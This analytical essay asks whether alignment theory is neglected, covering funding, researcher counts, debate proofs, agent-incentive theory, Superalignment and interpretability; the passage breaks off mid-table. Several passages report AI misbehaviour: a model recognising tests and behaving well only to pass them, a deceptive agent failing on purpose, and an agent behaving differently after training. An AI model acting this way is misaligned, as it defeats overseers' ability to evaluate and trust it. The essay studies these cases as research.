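These motives did not keep large American companies in basic research. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that the share of corporate R&D spending that went to research, as opposed to development, fell from 28% in 1985 to under 20% in 2015. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. By the 1980s, managers were less likely to think of Bell Labs than of Xerox, whose laboratory invented the graphical user interface that Apple and Microsoft later profited from.

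Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi also found, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), that company scientists published less over time in a range of industries, though not in biotechnology. The drop was especially large in basic and high-impact journals. If firms were still doing the science but keeping it secret, the drop should have been largest in applied journals, whose contents are closest to a product. Buyers also paid less over time for the scientific output of firms they acquired, while the price they paid for patents held steady or rose. The economists conclude that science remained useful for invention but that doing it in-house had become less valuable to the firm.

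Firms that became less diversified also published less, as Nelson's argument about broad firms would predict. The results fit less well with the idea that firms will do more science to build absorptive capacity. Firms with stronger science cited more recent discoveries in their patents, so their scientists apparently helped them keep up, but many firms cut back on science anyway.

All this supports the claim that large companies tend to leave basic research to others. It is only indirect evidence about AI developers, because the publication data end in the 2000s, before today's companies or their products existed.

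### Specialisation as a rival explanation

The decline of corporate science might also be a good thing. Large firms may have withdrawn because universities and start-ups had become better at research, so that each now specializes in what it does best. On this account, AI companies leave theory to others because their own time is better spent on other work.

A party has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it gives up the least by doing it. Suppose a researcher at an AI company could complete either ten experiments or two pieces of theory a year, while a university researcher without access to the newest models could complete either two experiments or two pieces of theory. Although they are equally good theorists, the company researcher gives up five experiments for each piece of theory and the university researcher gives up only one, so it makes sense for the university to do the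 theory.

If companies do little theory because they specialise in other work, their small output is not a sign of failure. The case for outsiders doing theory is also stronger, because they give up less to do it. But specialisation does not guarantee that outsiders will do enough. Universities and charities need funding, and companies may not pay for work that mostly benefits others.

The division of labour can also go wrong when start-ups are plentiful, because large firms may rely on them too much and do too little research of their own. In Arora and colleagues' model of this division, a large firm can profit from bringing a start-up's invention to market even when several similar inventions would have done just as well. The firm wins customers, but society gains little from one more version of the same thing.

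### The streetlight explanation

Researchers everywhere may prefer problems on which they can make visible progress, in which case profit has little to do with why this research is left undone. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues along these lines in a 2024 forum post, *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*. He compares the field to the drunk man in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them somewhere else. He thinks most people in AI safety work on problems that are easy to make progress on, instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. A researcher who picks a hard problem may have nothing to show funders and colleagues for years, when a tractable one would soon have produced results.

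This would affect a charity or a university as much as a company. It also isn't limited to AI. Arrow mentions the economist Charles Hitch's argument that governments, too, are biased against risky research. If Wentworth is right, moving theory out of the companies will not do much good by itself. A funder would also have to protect researchers from the pressure to produce something every year.

His argument is harder to apply to individual cases, because people disagree about which research would solve alignment. A researcher who gives up agent foundations for experiments may be choosing work where progress is easier, or may have concluded that the experiments matter more.

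### How to tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict that companies will do little slow alignment theory, so the fact that they do little doesn't show which explanation is right. The explanations make different predictions about other kinds of work.

| Kind of work | If profit is the cause | If specialisation is the cause | If quick feedback is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow theory by outsiders with secure funding | Common | Common | Rare |
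| Cheap theory inside companies that would soon improve a product | Common | Rare | Common |
| Slow safety experiments inside companies that need the largest models but do not help the product | Rare | Common | Rare |

The best test of Wentworth's explanation is what researchers work on when they have secure, long-term funding and do not need to please a company. The second condition matters because commercial incentives also affect people outside the companies. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind has reason to choose a topic those companies value. If such students avoid theory, commercial incentives may still be the cause.

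The profit and specialisation explanations predict different behaviour when companies' technical advantages conflict with their commercial interests. Interpretability is an imperfect example. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve its methods without the largest models, which makes it well suited to universities. If companies specialised according to their technical advantages, they should have left much of this work to universities, yet it was one of their most popular subjects. This suggests that specialisation is not the full explanation, but it is weak evidence for the profit motive, since so much of the work came from Anthropic and interpretability's value to products was uncertain.

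A change in the law would be more informative. Suppose a government required developers to give strong theoretical reasons to believe a model was safe before selling it. If profit is the main obstacle, companies should soon start hiring theorists or, if specialisation also matters, paying universities and nonprofits to do the work. If the main obstacle is that researchers dislike problems with slow feedback, companies would offer the money and still struggle to find people who would stay with the hard problems.

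## How much of this research is being done, and who pays

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on how to develop AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better use of human feedback and 24% were on mechanistic interpretability. Two papers, or 3%, were on safety by design, which includes agent foundations and mathematical safety guarantees. Delaney and colleagues listed safety by design among three lines of research that might progress slowly without support from governments, charities or universities.

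The count is now more than two years old, and it covers only three companies. It is also less exact than the percentages suggest.

### What the paper counts miss

Delaney and colleagues included a paper if a company had published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found papers by affiliated first authors by searching the titles in an online preprint archive for certain safety terms. They put each paper only in the category that fit it best.

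Each of these rules can lose some theory. A proof by a university mathematician and three co-authors from Google DeepMind would count only if the company also put it on its website. The search would miss a proof whose title used none of the chosen terms. Theory can also end up under another heading, as with debate between AI systems, which has a good deal of mathematics behind it but which Delaney and colleagues treated as a way of improving human feedback. The safety-by-design category has only two papers, so moving one in or out would change its size by half.

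A Google DeepMind researcher checked the part of the list he knew best and said it missed about half of the company's interpretability work from the period. The missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and the company's website did not link to them, so they were left out to treat all three companies alike. Even so, Anthropic's informal interpretability updates counted because its website listed them as papers, while similar blog posts from Google DeepMind did not. If the search could miss half of the company's work on a popular subject, it could easily have missed two or three theory papers, and two more would have doubled the safety-by-design category.

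The count also leaves out unpublished research. Companies may keep a result to themselves because it would help competitors build better models, because it has implications for national security, or because nobody wants to write it up. The first reason applies least to theory that is years from use in a product. If companies mostly hide commercially useful work, theory's share of their safety research is even smaller than its share of their papers. But early theory often consists of notes and forum posts, which the count mostly excludes.

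Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) and 795 from six American universities. Safety papers made up 15–18% of the companies' output and 12–13% of the universities', depending on whether the published totals for each group already include the safety papers. For much of their analysis, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This avoids crediting the whole paper to the first author's institution.

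These figures show that the companies publish a fair amount of safety research, but they contain almost no information about theory. Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" to mean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after a model's initial training. They found most of their papers by searching a database for terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, and a paper on the five-and-ten problem would not need any of these terms. Their sample did not include nonprofits such as ARC. They describe the companies' research as "theoretical" in the sense that it studies models in isolation from their use in the real world, but most of that research is training and testing.

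Strauss and colleagues were worried about a different gap, since only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical use. Alignment theory is therefore not the only topic with a small share of company papers, and someone who wanted more research on medical chatbots could similarly argue that it is neglected.

A newer survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers work by companies, universities, nonprofits and individuals in the year to November 2025. Of its about 800 links, 65 (roughly 8%) are papers and posts listed under its nine lines of theory. This share is higher than the 3% for company papers partly because the survey includes work from outside companies and accepts blog posts, which agent foundations researchers often write instead of papers.

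### How many people do it

Arb Research also estimated how many full-time researchers work on each line. The table gives some of its figures.

| Line of research | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (training current models to behave better) | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering (working out what computations a network performs) | 100–200 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
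| Guaranteed-safe AI (proving that a system's outputs meet a formal safety specification) | 10–100 |
| Learning dynamics (how structure forms in a network during training) | 10–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method would work with enough data and training) | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's current approach) | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds learn the same concepts) | 1–10 |
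| Tiling agents (how an agent can change itself and keep its goals) | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two to be aligned) | 3 |

The last five lines and three similar ones in the survey's theory section add up to between 14 and 73 people. That total does not include agent foundations, which has eight named researchers. Even at the upper end, the eight lines have only about one researcher for every seven working on iterative alignment.

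These are rough guesses. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and says its staff are not specialists in most of the subjects. A range of 1–10 people could mean a lone researcher or a small institute. Adding the lines also counts some people twice. For example, Abram Demski appears under agent foundations and tiling agents, and John Wentworth appears under two of the eight lines in the total. Someone from AE Studio, a company covered in the survey, pointed out that an early version gave made-up titles for three of its papers, although the links were correct. Arb Research has since fixed the titles.

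*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and their full-time staff. One reader thought it missed dozens of organisations that do at least some work on AI safety. This kind of count is especially likely to miss theorists who work alone or in a university mathematics department.

The name of a research line can also be misleading. "Extracting latent knowledge" sounds like the ELK problem, and Arb Research lists Christiano among the people associated with it. But much of the work listed for 2025 consists of experiments on existing models, such as trying to recover a secret that researchers had trained a model to hide. A count of people working on ELK could reasonably be 20–40 if it includes these experimenters, or 1–10 if it includes only those who continue ARC's theoretical programme. Only the second count measures how neglected the theory is.

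### The dispute over "almost nobody"

A forum post of 12 June 2026 by Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), *PSA*, set off an argument about these numbers. In the original title, they claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called that title "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to say that almost nobody is *directly* working on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote the post after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was doing this work. They weren't necessarily saying it was a mistake that so few people do it, and neither of them works on alignment.

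Their short list of people working directly on the problem consisted of ARC, probably Sequent (now called Resolution, which had launched the day before), parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academic and independent researchers. They classed most other safety work, including control, policy and tests for dangerous capabilities, as indirect.

One commenter rejected the headcount in *PSA*, replying that there were probably "a few hundred people" doing what he would call direct alignment work. He included research on supervising AI systems, how training generalises, interpretability, and provoking bad behaviour to study it. He expected many lessons from today's models to remain useful as AI becomes more capable. But he agreed that more people should do foundational research, which he thought machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community were underrating.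 He considered ARC's research some of the most promising on methods that would work at any level of capability.

Other commenters questioned which research should count. One asked why ARC's ambitious attempt to explain neural networks counted when interpretability research that builds on current methods did not. Another objected to including debate, since it only produces a training signal and would probably not keep working for arbitrarily capable AI. The same commenter pointed out that "aligning superintelligence" could mean finding methods that work however capable AI becomes, or methods that work on the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. The second task might be much easier, and many more people could claim to be working on it.

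Arb Research's figures show how much the number of researchers depends on which work is counted. Its eight theory lines have 14–73 people. Adding learning dynamics, which overlaps with the learning theory that AISI wants to fund, raises the range to 24–123, and adding guaranteed-safe AI raises it to 34–223. If training current models to behave better also counts, the total is well over 500. These totals all come from the same survey, so they don't differ because one survey found more researchers than another.

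The narrow count of researchers is the right one for the argument from neglect, provided the benefits are counted just as narrowly. The title of *PSA* makes that condition easy to forget. Readers who take "almost nobody" to describe all attempts to make superintelligent AI safe will overestimate what one more theorist would add.

A 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, had already made a similar complaint when there were about 300 alignment researchers, many of them doing "blue-sky theory". By 2026, much more of the field was experimental.

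### Who pays

Most of the older funding for alignment theory came as modest grants from a few sources. Arb Research lists four funders for the learning-theoretic agenda, which has about three researchers: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two British government bodies (AISI and the research agency ARIA), and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical AI safety research across 21 research areas.

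The sums have since become much larger. AISI created the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million (roughly $35 million) for research by outside teams. Some of the money comes from OpenAI. The fund's agenda covers other subjects besides AISI's questions about learning theory, so only part of the money goes to theory.

The biggest change is Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution of $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The $108 million alone is 2.7 times what Open Philanthropy had offered for all 21 areas the year before. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. This suggests that lack of money was no longer the main obstacle for a well-known team with an ambitious plan.

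Not all of the grant will pay for theory. Resolution does experimental research and is hiring engineers as well as theorists. It will spend some of the grant on small and medium-sized experiments and some on AI systems that help with mathematical reasoning. It plans to pay well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities, so each dollar will buy less of a researcher's time than it would there. A small part of the grant will go to alignment researchers outside Resolution and to services that the field shares.

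Company spending would be the natural comparison, but the available figures do not show how much goes to safety, let alone to theory. Arb Research's review estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large Western developers it covers, and less than 1% at one of them. These shares cannot be converted into budgets, because much of the cost of AI research is computing power. The review also gives Google DeepMind's stated spending in 2024 as £1.3 billion, but warns that this leaves out most of the real total, including the computing power for its Gemini models.

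### How far the new money weakens the claim

Under logarithmic returns, doubling a field's budget halves the value of the next dollar. A rough calculation of how much the Resolution grant could weaken the case for funding theory rests on three assumptions: every researcher costs $300,000 a year, the grant lasts four years, and half of it goes to theory. At that rate, the 14–73 people in Arb Research's eight theory lines cost between $4.2 million and $21.9 million a year, and 500 people working on iterative alignment cost $150 million. The table shows how much more good the next dollar would do if spent on theory than on iterative alignment, if the two were equally important and tractable.

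| | If 14 people did theory | If 73 people did theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | 36 times | 7 times |
| With the $108 million | 8 times | 4 times |
| With the full $160 million | 6 times | 4 times |

On these assumptions, the grant removes most of the advantage if the field was tiny and a little under half of it if the field was larger. Theory still looks neglected in every case. But an advantage of four times would disappear if theory were only a quarter as tractable as iterative alignment, whereas an advantage of 36 times could survive quite serious doubts about whether the research will work.

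The true advantage could be larger than the table shows, because 500 is a minimum and researchers at AI companies probably cost far more than $300,000 a year once computing power is included. It could also be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the Alignment Project, agent foundations and any other theory the survey missed.

Money is also a poor measure of the work if there are too few theorists to hire. Irving, who co-founded Resolution, was already on Arb Research's list as one of the people working on asymptotic guarantees at AISI. If Resolution recruits mainly from existing theory groups, the field's budget will rise by much more than its headcount. If the field had 73 people and gained none, the $108 million would raise its funding by 62%, but its effective resources by only 27% on the square-root measure suggested by the commenter from 80,000 Hours. An extra grant would then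 be worth less than the table implies. Resolution is counting on AI systems that can do some of the mathematics, which would ease the shortage.

The new money also comes largely from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which is Resolution's only funder so far and supports many of the smaller groups. A donor judging whether theory will still be neglected in two years therefore has to predict what Coefficient Giving will do. Resolution also expects much more money to reach AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If some of that goes to theory, a grant made now would mainly let work start earlier.

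The grant changes much less for the slowest research. Resolution wants to keep pace with companies that may build superintelligent AI within a few years, so it has more reason to fund someone trying to predict what a training run will produce than someone trying to define what an agent would have got by choosing differently. Unless they get money through Resolution's regranting or from other donors, the few people working on agent foundations could remain about as neglected as in 2025, even as funding for "alignment theory" grows several times over.

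## Theory that the companies do fund

AI companies started two well-known lines of alignment theory and have funded other safety research with no promise of a quick return. These cases most weaken the neglectedness argument where the research is large, lasts for years, is protected from product deadlines and deals with the worst case, as ARC's does.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a form of scalable oversight in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, each trying to convince a human judge that it has said the most true and useful things. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.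 The judge can't compare every destination but can check how long the express service takes. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would mean each system does best by telling the truth.

The paper supports this hope with a result from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They worked out which questions H could settle with different amounts of help.

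| What the judge gets | Questions it can settle | Matching way to train an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | P: those it can answer quickly | Imitating correct answers |
| An answer with evidence | NP: those whose answers it can check quickly | Ratings of answers |
| An argument and one reply | Σ₂P, a larger class | A game with two moves |
| A debate of polynomial length | PSPACE: those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate |

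The last row is the main theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play leads to the right answer. The proof uses a textbook fact, which is that every such problem has the form of a game. The answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can make an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can answer with x₂, and so on until H accepts her case.

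Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could check her total by testing every number, because there are more than 10³⁰ of them. Alice also states how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

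Irving and colleagues described these arguments as "analogies only". They did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE, and a human judge makes mistakes that H does not. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

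### What later versions repaired

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater do unlimited work, but a real debater might know the right answer and lack the time to defend it against a clever liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), written at Google DeepMind, fixes this problem. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. If a model drafts a long contract, for example, one debater writes out the full reasoning behind it, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and a person checks only that step. The theorems also cover human judgements that vary at random.

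The drawback is that the honest debater must write out its whole argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. A debate can be much shorter if Alice splits her claim into parts and defends only one of them, but this allows a trick called an obfuscated argument. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which could take far more time than he has.

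*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. He estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and she has to pick one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she gains in proportion to his error. With ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, on which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten again, his error falls to about one point.

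The paper proves that an honest Alice who can answer every part of her argument wins this game against any Bob, as long as the argument is stable. It also proves that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can stop a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, whether or not her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

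For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so the same 1% chance of error per step could make it certain that some step is wrong. Under these rules, Alice can lose with an argument like this proof even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest handing such proofs to a computer proof checker instead. Another limitation is that the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

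Work on the theory continues. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of checks a judge makes on the debate need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of checks. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods that use one AI system instead of two.

Researchers have worked on debate theory for eight years, but no single company has supported the work throughout. Irving worked on it at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, and is now at Resolution. Two researchers who co-wrote the prover-estimator paper were still at Google DeepMind in July 2026. Three of their co-authors, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Google DeepMind's contribution is therefore important but small, and it has depended on help from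 universities.

Debate also has a clearer route to a product than most alignment theory. The papers use drafting contracts and reviewing code as examples, and customers would pay for an AI system that did either reliably. Google DeepMind's support counts somewhat against Delaney and colleagues' prediction that companies would neglect debate, but it is weaker evidence about theory with no commercial use.

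The proofs partly meet ARC's standard, because they allow for a dishonest debater that uses any strategy within its computing power. But the prover-estimator guarantees hold on average over many questions, and they concern the behaviour the game rewards. ARC's breaker could still describe a model that debates honestly during training and behaves differently afterwards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a full safety argument based on debate still "has a lot more holes to fill", including how to handle systematic mistakes by the human judges.

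### Google DeepMind's theory of agents

Google DeepMind has also funded mathematics with no obvious product in view. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents an agent's situation as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The arrows alone show which facts the agent could benefit from observing and which events it could benefit from controlling. A developer could use such a diagram to check whether a program that sorts job applications has an incentive to use the applicants' ethnicity, or whether an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward mechanism. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) then corrected the definitions, which had exaggerated agents' incentives by including events that the agents could not feasibly bring about.

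A later result concerns what an agent must know. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether an AI system could become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning how its world works. They prove that it could not, under these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
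- The chance that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent sees the complete state of the world, has at least two possible actions, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can see what the agent does when given different goals can then estimate the chance P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

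√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 50% and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the true value. With goals of 10,001 steps, the estimate is within 0.75 points.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot will try a door 100 times and must first commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent robot commits to the likelier one. An observer can learn roughly how often the door opens by changing the 30 until the robot switches. Richens and his co-authors tried a version of this method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. It worked well even though the agents broke the last assumption by failing completely at some goals. The estimates improved as the agents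 learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that optimises only for the next step needs no such model. The theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a model, not that the agent plans with it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt had already proved a similar result, that agents that cope with changes in their surroundings have to learn what causes what. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to worlds the agent sees only in part.

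The theorem's use for safety is still some way off. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the world to check an agent's plans before it acts. People may be unable to build such a model themselves, but the theorem suggests that they could extract one from the agent.

This programme is better evidence than debate that a company will fund long-horizon theory. It had begun by 2019, and no product appears to depend on it. The 2025 paper's four authors all worked at Google DeepMind. Arb Research lists a Causal Incentives Working Group among the company's safety teams, and *PSA* describes some of the company's research as agent foundations.

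However, the agent in the 2025 theorem is more like Alexei, who stands outside his video game, than Emmy, who is part of her world. It sees everything, and the result of each possible action is fixed before it chooses, so the five-and-ten problem cannot arise. The theorem also assumes that the agent tries to achieve whatever goal it receives. A deceptive agent could fail on purpose and give a false picture of what it knows, which is the kind of case that worries worst-case theorists.

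Anthropic and OpenAI show much less sign of theory. The team behind Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes its work as machine learning research. Nearly all of the 19 articles the blog lists from January to July 2026 are about experiments on models, or tools and tests for them. The article closest to theory discusses the idea that Claude, Anthropic's model, is something like a character in a story. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI in 2025, and no named successor to Superalignment, which had been the company's most ambitious safety team.

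### Superalignment

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024, Fortune) reports that the team never received anything close to that. Kahn's six sources said that the team's quarterly budgets were far smaller and that OpenAI routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the team's actual share was 1–2%, often on the oldest hardware.

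One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year, or 1–2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second schedule, a small share in the first year would not have broken the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them.

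Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took their reply to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe.

Superalignment also had little protection inside the company. Kahn's sources said only Sutskever had enough influence to get computing power for it. He lost that influence after he voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned. Most of the sources said the shortage of computing power then got worse, though one said it had existed from the beginning.

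Several AI safety experts outside OpenAI thought that closing the team might help. They told The Information that keeping it apart from the company's other researchers may have been a mistake because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. On that view, the research could have continued inside other teams. But many of the people who might have continued it left. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August 2024, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

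Superalignment was large for this field, with 25 people compared with Arb Research's low estimate of 14 across eight lines of theory. But it is weak evidence about theory, since its main published result was an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. Such experiments use chips that the company could otherwise use for products. Theorists need salaries but relatively few chips, so managers have less reason to cut theory when computing power is short. A theory team would still have needed someone powerful to defend it, because Superalignment had little security even with a public promise.

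### Interpretability as a slow programme

Anthropic has supported mechanistic interpretability for much longer. It wrote most of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' sample, which begins in 2022, and it still had a dedicated team in 2025. Most of this research is experimental, so it is not theory in the sense that matters here, but it shows that a company can support safety research for years before it has a practical use.

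*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one such use in Anthropic's pre-release testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the network's internal activity that went with recognising a test, and they subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%.

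The simple method was useful without requiring a complete understanding of the model. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, makes this point in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) and notes that the method worked better than more complex ones. The method still falls well short of a worst-case guarantee, because it only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests, and the researchers had to know what to look for.

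By then, Nanda's team had given up its original goal of working out everything that a network computes. It decided to concentrate on more limited problems whose solutions would help make advanced AI safe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons for the change:

- Complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already produced useful results.
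- AI was advancing quickly, which created new problems and new opportunities to study them.
- The team thought its skills would be valuable in other areas of safety that few people were working on.
- Researchers had found it easy to fool themselves about their progress without an objective task to measure it.

The last reason came from the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. These tools break down a network's internal activity into a small number of active features that researchers hope to interpret. The team got the features to reproduce the original activity more accurately, but couldn't tell how much accuracy was enough or what the improvement meant. It learned more by predicting that a classifier built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and finding that this was mostly wrong.

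None of the stated reasons is commercial. They fit Wentworth's streetlight explanation better than the profit explanation, since the team moved towards work with quicker feedback. However, the team first spent a long time trying one of the main approaches to the hard problem and was disappointed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead", although the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The essay says more cautiously that the ambitious goals might still be achievable with enough time and investment.

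One commenter on the essay objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries in this way. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that comparing interpretability with simpler methods on practical tasks favours whatever improves the score, which may not improve understanding. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, which can reduce risk substantially.

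The Google DeepMind team changed its goals for scientific reasons, with no sign that managers had cut its budget. A company can therefore lose interest in a long-term question even while it continues to pay the same people, which is a risk for anyone who relies on companies to support slow research.

### OpenAI's grant to outsiders

OpenAI has also paid outside researchers to do this kind of research, giving $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to AISI's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including research that would still matter if today's main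 methods stopped working as AI advances.

OpenAI is one of the companies that the argument for outside theory criticises, but its own reasoning is close to that argument. It says it wants outsiders to do foundational work that is "uncorrelated" with the dominant approach, which resembles Christiano's case for an independent bet. The fund covers subjects including computational complexity, game theory and cryptography.

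The grant protects research well from product deadlines. OpenAI has no say in which projects receive money, because AISI runs the selection and had already reviewed the proposals. The grant is weaker in size and duration, and it supports only one funding round. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's share would pay for about five of the largest or 110 of the smallest. The whole $7.5 million is about 7% of what Coefficient Giving has promised Resolution.

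OpenAI's explanation fits the view that companies do little theory because they specialise in other work. It would also be convenient for a company that preferred not to fund theory itself.

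## Whether neglect is a sign that the research is unpromising

AI companies, charities and universities have had more than a decade to take up alignment theory, and most of them have given it little or no money. Many of the people who made these decisions are capable, know the subject well and worry about AI themselves. They may have concluded that the research would not work. The argument from neglect relies on the formula k/R for the value of the next dollar, in which a smaller budget, R, means a higher value. But R may be small because funders saw that k, which includes tractability, is small.

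### How much a refusal should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a refusal should lower one's opinion of the research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line of theory starts with a 20% chance of being tractable. A company considers it and passes. Since the company has little to gain from the work even if it succeeds, it would pass 90% of the time on a tractable line and 98% of the time on an intractable one. After the refusal, the chance that the line is tractable is

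(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.19

A charity that wants only to reduce the risk from AI has less reason than an AI company to reject good theory. Suppose it would reject 40% of tractable lines of research and 90% of intractable ones. If a line had a 20% chance of being tractable, the charity's rejection would lower that chance to 10%.

| Who passes | How often, if the line is tractable | How often, if it is not | Chance that it is tractable, after the refusal |
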